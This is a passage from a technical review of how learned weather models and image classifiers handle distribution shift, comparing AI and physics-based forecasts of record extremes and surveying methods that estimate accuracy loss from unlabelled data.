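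Every training set still included winter storms from outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. These storms did not help the networks, because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. Checking only the global range of pressures would have wrongly suggested that the training data covered strong tropical cyclones.

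The networks trained without strong storms still predicted the tracks of Category 5 cyclones about as well as those trained on the full dataset. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and these winds are not rare.

The failure did not show up in average accuracy either. The complete, control and storm-free versions were similarly accurate on global weather, on tropical weather and on storms of Categories 1 and 2. Strong cyclones cover so little of the globe that even large errors in them hardly change an average. If they cover 0.5% of the grid points and the error there is double the usual level, the global average error rises by 0.5%.

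A common suggestion is to build physical laws into such models. In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force roughly balances the forces due to the Earth's rotation and the curved path of the wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is the gravitational acceleration, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, and f a factor that depends on latitude. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but they did so whether or not the training data contained strong storms. The missing balance therefore does not explain why only one version failed on intensity.

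The experiment is unusually well controlled, but it has two limits as a guide to practice. The networks trained without strong storms were trained on nothing above Category 2 and tested on Category 5. Real archives already contain Category 5 storms, so a forecaster would want to know how a model handles storms slightly stronger than any in the archive. The experiment also covers only FourCastNet, which took relatively little compute to train. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the problem because they learn in much the same way. That is plausible, but the results from PhysBiasBench and the robot benchmarks are reasons not to assume that other models will fail in the same pattern.

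### Twice the record rainfall in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city. The highest such total in the training period was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues studied forecasts of this storm from GraphCast (Google DeepMind), AIFS (ECMWF) and FuXi (a team in Shanghai).

Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak of more than 50 mm but underestimated the three-day total by about 10% and 15%, respectively. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm. FuXi got the time and place right, but five days ahead it predicted only about 25 mm, less than the old local record.

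The wind and the humidity were each high for Dubai but within the range previously seen there. Their combination was new and carried more moisture northward than any earlier case in the region. However, the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere between 20° and 50° north with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours, so the models had trained on comparable events.

To find out whether the skill came from other regions, the researchers first calculated which parts of the input influence the predicted rain over Dubai six hours later. These parts were spread over the whole globe for GraphCast and over a wide band of latitude for AIFS. This is weak evidence, as Sun and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model can be sensitive to distant weather without having learned from distant storms, and a network that uses only nearby input could still apply what it learned in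 one region to another, because it uses the same weights everywhere.

They then trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from every similar storm outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. If the model had learned only from weaker storms near Dubai, it should have kept its skill. Its forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to slightly above 30 mm, though it still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

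This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learned elsewhere to Dubai, but weaker evidence about extrapolation. The cap left violent storms in the data but paired them with too little rain, so the network learned to predict too little rain from them. A network that had never seen those storms might have predicted more rain than one trained to predict 30 mm from them. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing the storms altogether.

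Events inside the global training range were not necessarily easier to forecast. The five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 were each about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included rainfall of 126 mm. For one of these storms, in Florida, it predicted about 60 mm instead of 90, a larger relative error than in Dubai, where the rain had broken the record by more than 80%.

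One likely reason is smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, and training can make this worse. If a model predicts a small area of heavy rain slightly to one side of its true position, the error counts twice, for rain where none fell and for no rain where it did, so a blurred forecast has a smaller average error. FuXi, which its developers tuned for long forecasts, lost the most detail. One day ahead, it predicted 44 mm for Dubai, well above the local record, so the storm's novelty does not explain FuXi's poor five-day forecast.

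### Records of heat, cold and wind

Single storms are weak evidence because researchers may pick them for being interesting. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every record set on land outside Antarctica in 2020. A record is a value that exceeds everything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The paper compares the learned models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

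| Record | Cases in 2020 | Learned models as the margin grows | HRES as the margin grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | Increasingly too cool | Slightly too cool |
| Cold | 32,991 | Increasingly too warm | Nearly constant error |
| Wind | 53,345 | Increasingly too weak | Slightly too weak |

The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate on all three kinds of records at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit near the local record.

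Most of these records probably do not require the kind of extrapolation tested in the cyclone experiment. A temperature of 35 °C may be a record in one town but normal in another, and the model was trained on data from both. Such records should therefore be only moderately difficult under the ranking above.

The growing error also has a simpler possible explanation. All three learned models are deterministic, meaning that they give one forecast instead of a range, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature will be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C with equal probability, so the best forecast under squared error is 38 °C. The local record is 39 °C. On days that break it, the temperature averages 41 °C, so the forecast is 3 degrees too cool. On days that break it by at least 2 degrees, the forecast is 4 degrees too cool. The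 error grows with the margin even though the forecast is exactly the average of the possible outcomes.

This affects HRES less because it simulates one possible course of the weather, including extremes, rather than an average. To address the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and compared cases in which both models had predicted a record. HRES remained better in both checks, so the objection does not refute their result.

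However, they scored the standard learned models against one reconstruction of the weather, ERA5, and HRES against another, the initial states of ECMWF's own forecasts. This is common practice, but for records the choice of reference can change which forecast scores better. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when every forecast was scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when ECMWF's initial states were the reference. For the strength of record winds, HRES kept its advantage with either reference.

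*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) avoids the averaging problem in another way, by converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed even at record levels. But the conversion uses the outcomes being forecast, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a forecaster could have used it.

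### Forecasts that give a range

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the project, describes the models that Zhang and colleagues tested as an older generation in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Newer models produce an ensemble, which is a set of dozens of forecasts that differ in plausible ways. The share of forecasts that exceed a record is used as the probability of breaking it. IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, is the natural comparison for these newer models.

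Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared the physics-based ensemble IFS-ENS with two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

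Those figures use ECMWF's initial states as the truth. The year contains 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's initial states, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed, so Wessel and colleagues also used 5,778 weather stations. There, both learned models again did better than IFS-ENS. The learned models missed 50% to 52% of the records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS. Their advantage for heat is therefore real, but smaller than the first comparison suggests.

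Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at what happens as the margin grows. For a threshold u, they used the score

∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, from u to infinity,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x is the actual value, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and both missed records and false alarms raise it. For cold records, the integral covers values below the threshold instead. The table compares four learned ensembles with IFS-ENS two days ahead, first at the old record and then two local standard deviations beyond it.

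| Record | Cases at the record | Improvement over IFS-ENS | Cases far beyond | Improvement over IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18% to 34% | 28 | 55% to 62% |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34% to 41% | 203 | 20% to 42% |
| Wind | 2,971 | 16% to 19% for three models, −29% for one | 200 | Positive for three models, −37% for one |

The heat row is weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues than it first appears, because most of the learned models' advantage came from avoiding false alarms. IFS-ENS predicted extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. In the 28 cases where the heat really was that extreme, three of the four learned models scored worse than IFS-ENS. Those cases are neighbouring places and times that may belong to only a few heatwaves, so they are limited evidence. For cold, all four learned models also scored better than IFS-ENS when an extreme record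 actually occurred.

### Where cyclones go and how strong they get

The range of forecasts also matters for cyclones, because the average of several possible tracks can lie where the storm is unlikely to go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ensemble forecasts of 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. It turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability density at the storm's true position.

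For 2025, 41 storms appeared in enough members of every ensemble to be scored. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located the storm better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of them, and the operational GenCast for 78%. The lead was smaller in the earlier years. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat IFS-ENS on 68% of 106 storms, and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

FGN also placed the regions of strongest wind more accurately than GenCast or IFS-ENS, but its winds were too weak. In the first several days, its peak winds fell short by about as much as GenCast's, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. Wind and pressure were still correlated almost as strongly as in ECMWF's initial states, with a rank correlation of −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the initial states.

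ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would underestimate them too. Weak winds alone therefore do not show that these models fail to extrapolate. FGN and the operational GenCast received further training on ECMWF's more detailed initial states, but the strengths of their storms remained closer to those in ERA5.

The models' success at forecasting tracks also does not show that they can extrapolate. Their training data go back to 1979 and contain many cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and the evaluation includes every storm that reached at least Category 1. The models are comparable to the FourCastNet networks trained on the complete data, which also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Testing extrapolation would require retraining FGN without strong cyclones or finding a storm stronger than any in its training data.

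### How far the order held

Results from one model directly support ranking cyclones from familiar to regionally new to globally new by how hard their intensity is to forecast. But track forecasts lost little or no accuracy even in the supposedly hardest condition. A difficulty ranking for storms therefore needs to specify which quantity is being forecast, as with the two measures of stiffness in materials.

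The evidence on rainfall is more mixed. The Dubai storm shows that a regional record can be a mild shift for GraphCast and AIFS, but GraphCast did worse on heavier rain that was still within its global training range. How concentrated the rain is may matter as much as whether the training data include that amount. The studies of heat, cold and wind compare learned models with physics-based ones on local records. They help a weather service choose a model, but they cannot confirm the difficulty ranking, because they do not separate values that are new only locally from those that are new worldwide.

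The difficulty ranking is still useful, at least for planning before a storm occurs. A meteorologist can search the global archive for storms like one that might hit a particular city. The search has to match the type of storm as well as its strength, since examples of low pressure in winter storms did not help with forecasting tropical cyclones. During an actual forecast, however, nobody knows how strong the storm will become, and nothing in FourCastNet's false Category 3 forecast for Lee indicated that it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel, which would at least let forecasters notice when the two disagree.

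## Estimating the loss from the model and unlabelled data

Nothing in FourCastNet's forecast for Hurricane Lee revealed the error. A classifier's output is more informative because it includes a probability for each answer, and these probabilities tend to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can run the trained model on unlabelled target data and use the probabilities to estimate the transfer loss, without identifying the cause of the shift. They can then rank several targets in advance by their estimated loss for that model.

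### Counting confident predictions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called average thresholded confidence. The user runs the model on labelled source examples held out from training, and records its accuracy and its confidence in each answer. The user then picks a threshold so that the share of these examples with confidence above it equals the accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of unlabelled target examples with confidence above the same threshold.

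Suppose a model gets eight of ten source images right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55.

A threshold of 0.65 leaves eight of them above it. The two wrong answers need not be the two below, since only the totals have to match. On ten target images, the confidences are

0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.76, 0.71, 0.64, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51.

Five of the target confidences exceed 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 50% and the estimated loss is 30 points. Averaging the target confidences instead would have given an estimated accuracy of 72%.

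Garg and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the target. They adjusted the model's probabilities on source data before estimating its accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the true accuracy.

| Target data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
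| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

A new subgroup is a kind of animal or object that belongs to a known class but was absent from training. The estimates were worst for new subgroups, which fall outside the training coverage, where users most need a warning. An error of 18 points is too large to rank shifts whose losses differ by 10.

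### One set of inputs, two possible accuracies

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every kind of shift, because a change in P(Y|X) may not show up in unlabelled data.

The medical test with 90% sensitivity and specificity illustrates this. When the disease became rarer, the share of patients the test flagged fell from 18% to 10.8%, and its accuracy stayed at 90%. But a covariate shift, in which each result implies the same chance of disease as before, could produce the same fall. Positive results would then be correct 50% of the time and negative results 98.8% of the time, so accuracy would be 93.5%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled results perfectly, so no formula based on those results alone can give the correct accuracy in both cases.

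Average thresholded confidence therefore relies on an unstated assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a classifier uses one reliable clue and one shortcut. The estimate stays correct when the shortcut becomes misleading in the target data, but it becomes too optimistic when the reliable clue's range of values narrows.

### Accuracy on the line

Another approach uses many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models on the same source datasets and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line,

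Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For a second version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of source data moved a model along the line but not off it.

Such lines bear directly on whether a ranking measured on one model holds for another. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a = 0.834 and b = −0.228 for simulated fog on CIFAR-10, and a = 0.762 and b = −0.289 for simulated snow. These values imply the following accuracies:

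| Source accuracy | In fog | In snow |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.4% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% |

The two lines cross only at a source accuracy of about 20%. Every useful model close to both lines is therefore less accurate on snow than on fog, so testing one of these models would show which shift is harder for the others.

Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simplified case. Two classes have centres at μ and −μ, with noise of size σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α and the noise by γ, and adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ to μ. A linear classifier with weights θ has a source accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|), which gives

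Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ|θ|).

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers fall close to one line.

The argument fails if the noise affects some directions more than others. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction does the most harm to classifiers that rely on directions with little variation. Such noise reduced R² to 0.44 on CIFAR-10. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

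Extra training data can also put a model on a different line, because the data may contain information about the shift. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. This did not happen with satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with images all taken from above.

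The tumour slides from five hospitals are the clearest exception. Models with 95% source accuracy had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so random starting points do not fully explain the unstable rankings for these hospitals.

### Agreement between models

Fitting an accuracy line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues instead measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted agreement on the target against agreement on the source for many pairs. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks follows nearly the same one. For fog, the agreement line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. At a source accuracy of 95%, it gives an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%, about a point above the value from the accuracy line.

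The method needs at least three models, but these can be snapshots of a single network taken during training. The next table compares the more precise of the paper's two versions of the method with average thresholded confidence. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over many networks.

| Target data | R² of the agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
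| CIFAR-10 in fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The R² column is useful as a warning because users can calculate it without labels. In the last two rows, agreement does not follow a line and both methods have larger errors.

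This check can fail under concept shift. At the two invented hospitals with identical images and opposite labels, any two networks agree equally often at both, so agreement follows a line exactly, with a = 1 and b = 0, and the estimated loss is zero. But a model that scores 95% at the first hospital scores 5% at the second. Accuracy also follows a line, but with a slope of −1. Thresholded confidence also gives an estimated loss of zero, because the model's confidences are the same at both hospitals.

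### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten such estimators on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the Spearman correlation between an estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted the estimator as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shift | Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective estimators |
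|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated corruption | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Simulated corruption | ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Background | NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Background | Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Artistic style | OfficeHome | 0.91 | 0.94 | 5 |
| Artistic style | DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Time and region | FMoW (satellite images) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camera location | iWildCam (wildlife) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
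| New hospital | Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Demographics | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Nine of the ten estimators did well on simulated corruptions of CIFAR images. The tenth, an energy score, usually moved in the opposite direction to accuracy, which lowers the averages that Yu and colleagues publish. On CIFAR-10-C, the average is 0.75 with the energy score and 0.92 without it.

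Natural shifts were harder, with at least half of the estimators effective on only six of the 25 datasets. Thresholded confidence did better, scoring above 0.7 on 16 of them, but it failed on the hospital slides and the X-rays. Agreement ranked the tumour models closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order itself.

NICO++, which shows objects against changed backgrounds, is the main exception among natural shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest that its backgrounds mostly change P(X), and change P(Y|X) less than comparable datasets do. Waterbirds also changes the background, yet only one estimator was effective there. In its training data, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, and the test uses the group on which models do worst. Yu and colleagues suspect that models are confident but wrong in such cases. For example, a model may label a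 blond man as not blond because blond hair was associated with women in the training data. The physical cause is the same in both datasets, so it does not determine whether the loss can be estimated.

### Ranking shifts for one model

ODP-Bench ranks models on a fixed shift, whereas an engineer with one model needs to rank the shifts. An estimator that ranks models correctly on each shift can still rank the shifts incorrectly. Suppose it predicts accuracies of 80% and 70% for two models at one hospital, and 75% and 65% at another. The true accuracies are 70% and 60% at the first hospital, and 85% and 80% at the second. The estimator ranks the models correctly at both hospitals but gets the order of the hospitals wrong for both models.

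*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studied both tasks. Its most reliable measure, the nuclear norm, is high when each prediction is confident and the predictions together cover many classes. It is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which has a row for each image and a column for each class, scaled so that the maximum is 1. With two images and two classes, one confident prediction for each class gives 1. Two confident predictions for the same class give 0.71, and two undecided predictions give 0.5.

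For a fixed model, Deng and colleagues compared each measure with true accuracy across 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. The table shows R².

| Model | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.967 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
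| CLIP, ConvNeXt version | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.964 |

The nuclear norm followed the order of difficulty closely for all five models. Thresholded confidence worked for four but did poorly for ConvNeXt. Baek and colleagues similarly report a Spearman correlation of 0.995 for one ResNet-18 across the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

Ranking shifts for one model seems easier than comparing different models, at least with corruptions. In ODP-Bench, the nuclear norm's correlation across different models on ImageNet-C was only 0.60. A likely reason is that networks differ in how overconfident they are, which distorts comparisons between models but matters less for a single model.

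This is the best evidence that someone can rank shifts accurately without labelling any target data. However, most of these targets are simulated corruptions, on which nearly every method works. Deng and colleagues add a few natural datasets, such as sketches and photographs from unusual viewpoints, which fell close to the trend for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one, as it would be in most screening programmes. The studies also concern classifiers, whereas a surrogate that predicts only a temperature field outputs no class probabilities for these methods to use.

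*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence, because a shift can bias the model's own predictions, which other estimators rely on. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to give an interval that contains the true performance with a chosen probability, which would show users when two shifts are too close in difficulty to rank.

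### Splitting a measured loss into three parts

Once engineers have some target labels, they can also ask why the model lost accuracy. Cai and colleagues base their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), on their three-part formula for the transfer loss. For a hypothetical tumour classifier, the shared distribution S would give most weight to slides common at both hospitals.

| Slides | Share at source | Share at target | Share in S | Error at source | Error at target |
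|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Faint | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| New stain | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 40% |

The average error rises from 8% to 28.5%, a loss of 20.5 points. Applying the source errors to the shared mixture gives 10.4%, so 2.4 points come from harder but familiar slides. Using the target errors instead raises this to 14.4%, so 4 points come from a changed relation between image and label. Moving from the shared mixture to the full target adds the remaining 14.1 points, mostly from the new stain.

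Real data rarely fall into such neat groups, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When there are equal numbers of each, it weights each source example by the classifier's estimated probability that the example came from the target, and each target example by the estimated probability that it came from the source. Examples that the classifier confidently identifies correctly therefore count least.

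Different physical causes tend to appear in different terms:

- Harder but familiar cases: fog becomes more frequent on a road where the training data already included some, or a hospital receives more faint slides.
- A changed relation: a new annotator draws outlines differently, a thermometer drifts, or a carrot becomes heavier without looking different.
- Unfamiliar cases: a slab is thicker than any in training, a scanner produces unfamiliar colours, or a storm exceeds every earlier one.

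The assignment is not unique. A new scanner that also blurs small tumours changes P(Y|X), but if its images resemble none from the source, the method assigns the whole loss to unfamiliar cases. If source and target do not overlap at all, as in the hot rolling splits, there is no shared distribution, so the method cannot be applied.

DISDE needs target labels because two of its three terms contain the model's error on target data. It may need only enough to test a model, which can be far fewer than retraining requires. Cai and colleagues checked the method on employment predictions with known causes. When the training data contained nobody over 25, DISDE attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases, and adding older people raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, it attributed more of the loss to harder but familiar cases, and reweighting the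 existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In the move from West Virginia to Maryland, it attributed much of the loss to the changed relation. Adding education, which the researchers had deliberately left out, raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

They also used DISDE to study a DANN that classified satellite images no better than a model trained in the ordinary way. Alignment had reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels. Zhao and colleagues had constructed an example of this failure with intervals, and here it occurred in a real dataset.

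### Forecasts from source data alone

Some methods need no target data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, look at the cloud of points that each class of source images forms in a network's last internal layer. A cloud's effective dimension is roughly the number of directions of variation that matter for separating the classes. A second measure, the utility, falls when the network compresses the clouds more than separation requires. Low values of both suggest that the network has kept too few features.

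The researchers applied this to 20 architectures, each with an older version and a newer one that has higher accuracy on ImageNet. They predicted that the version with higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other image collections once they had retrained only the final layer for the new classes. The prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time, although this figure appears to include architectures for which the geometry yielded no prediction.

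The predictions were right 81% of the time for the RegNet family, which makes up eight of the 14 architectures with a prediction, but only 44% of the time for the three vision transformers, slightly worse than a coin toss. The method also did not extend to corrupted images with unchanged classes, where source accuracy was the best predictor.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use only a model's outputs. Their score compares how much the outputs differ between two X-rays of the same patient and between X-rays of different patients:

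score = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients).

A model that is sensitive to patient positioning or image exposure gets a low score. Across 44 chest X-ray models, the score had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three outside collections, but 0.31 on a fourth, where the models were tested only for pneumonia. The correlation averaged 0.715 across the four, compared with 0.38 for thresholded confidence, even though the latter used images from those collections.

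However, ranking the models by their performance on the source gave an average of 0.727, so for these X-rays the new score had no advantage for a developer who already has labelled source data. It was more useful on photographs, where it still correlated with target accuracy (0.66 to 0.95) after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for source accuracy. They warn that the score gets worse under concept shift.

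Forecasts of this kind can help someone choose a model, but they cannot rank shifts, because a model's score depends only on the source data. The score is the same whether the next hospital has a slightly brighter lamp or a different scanner.
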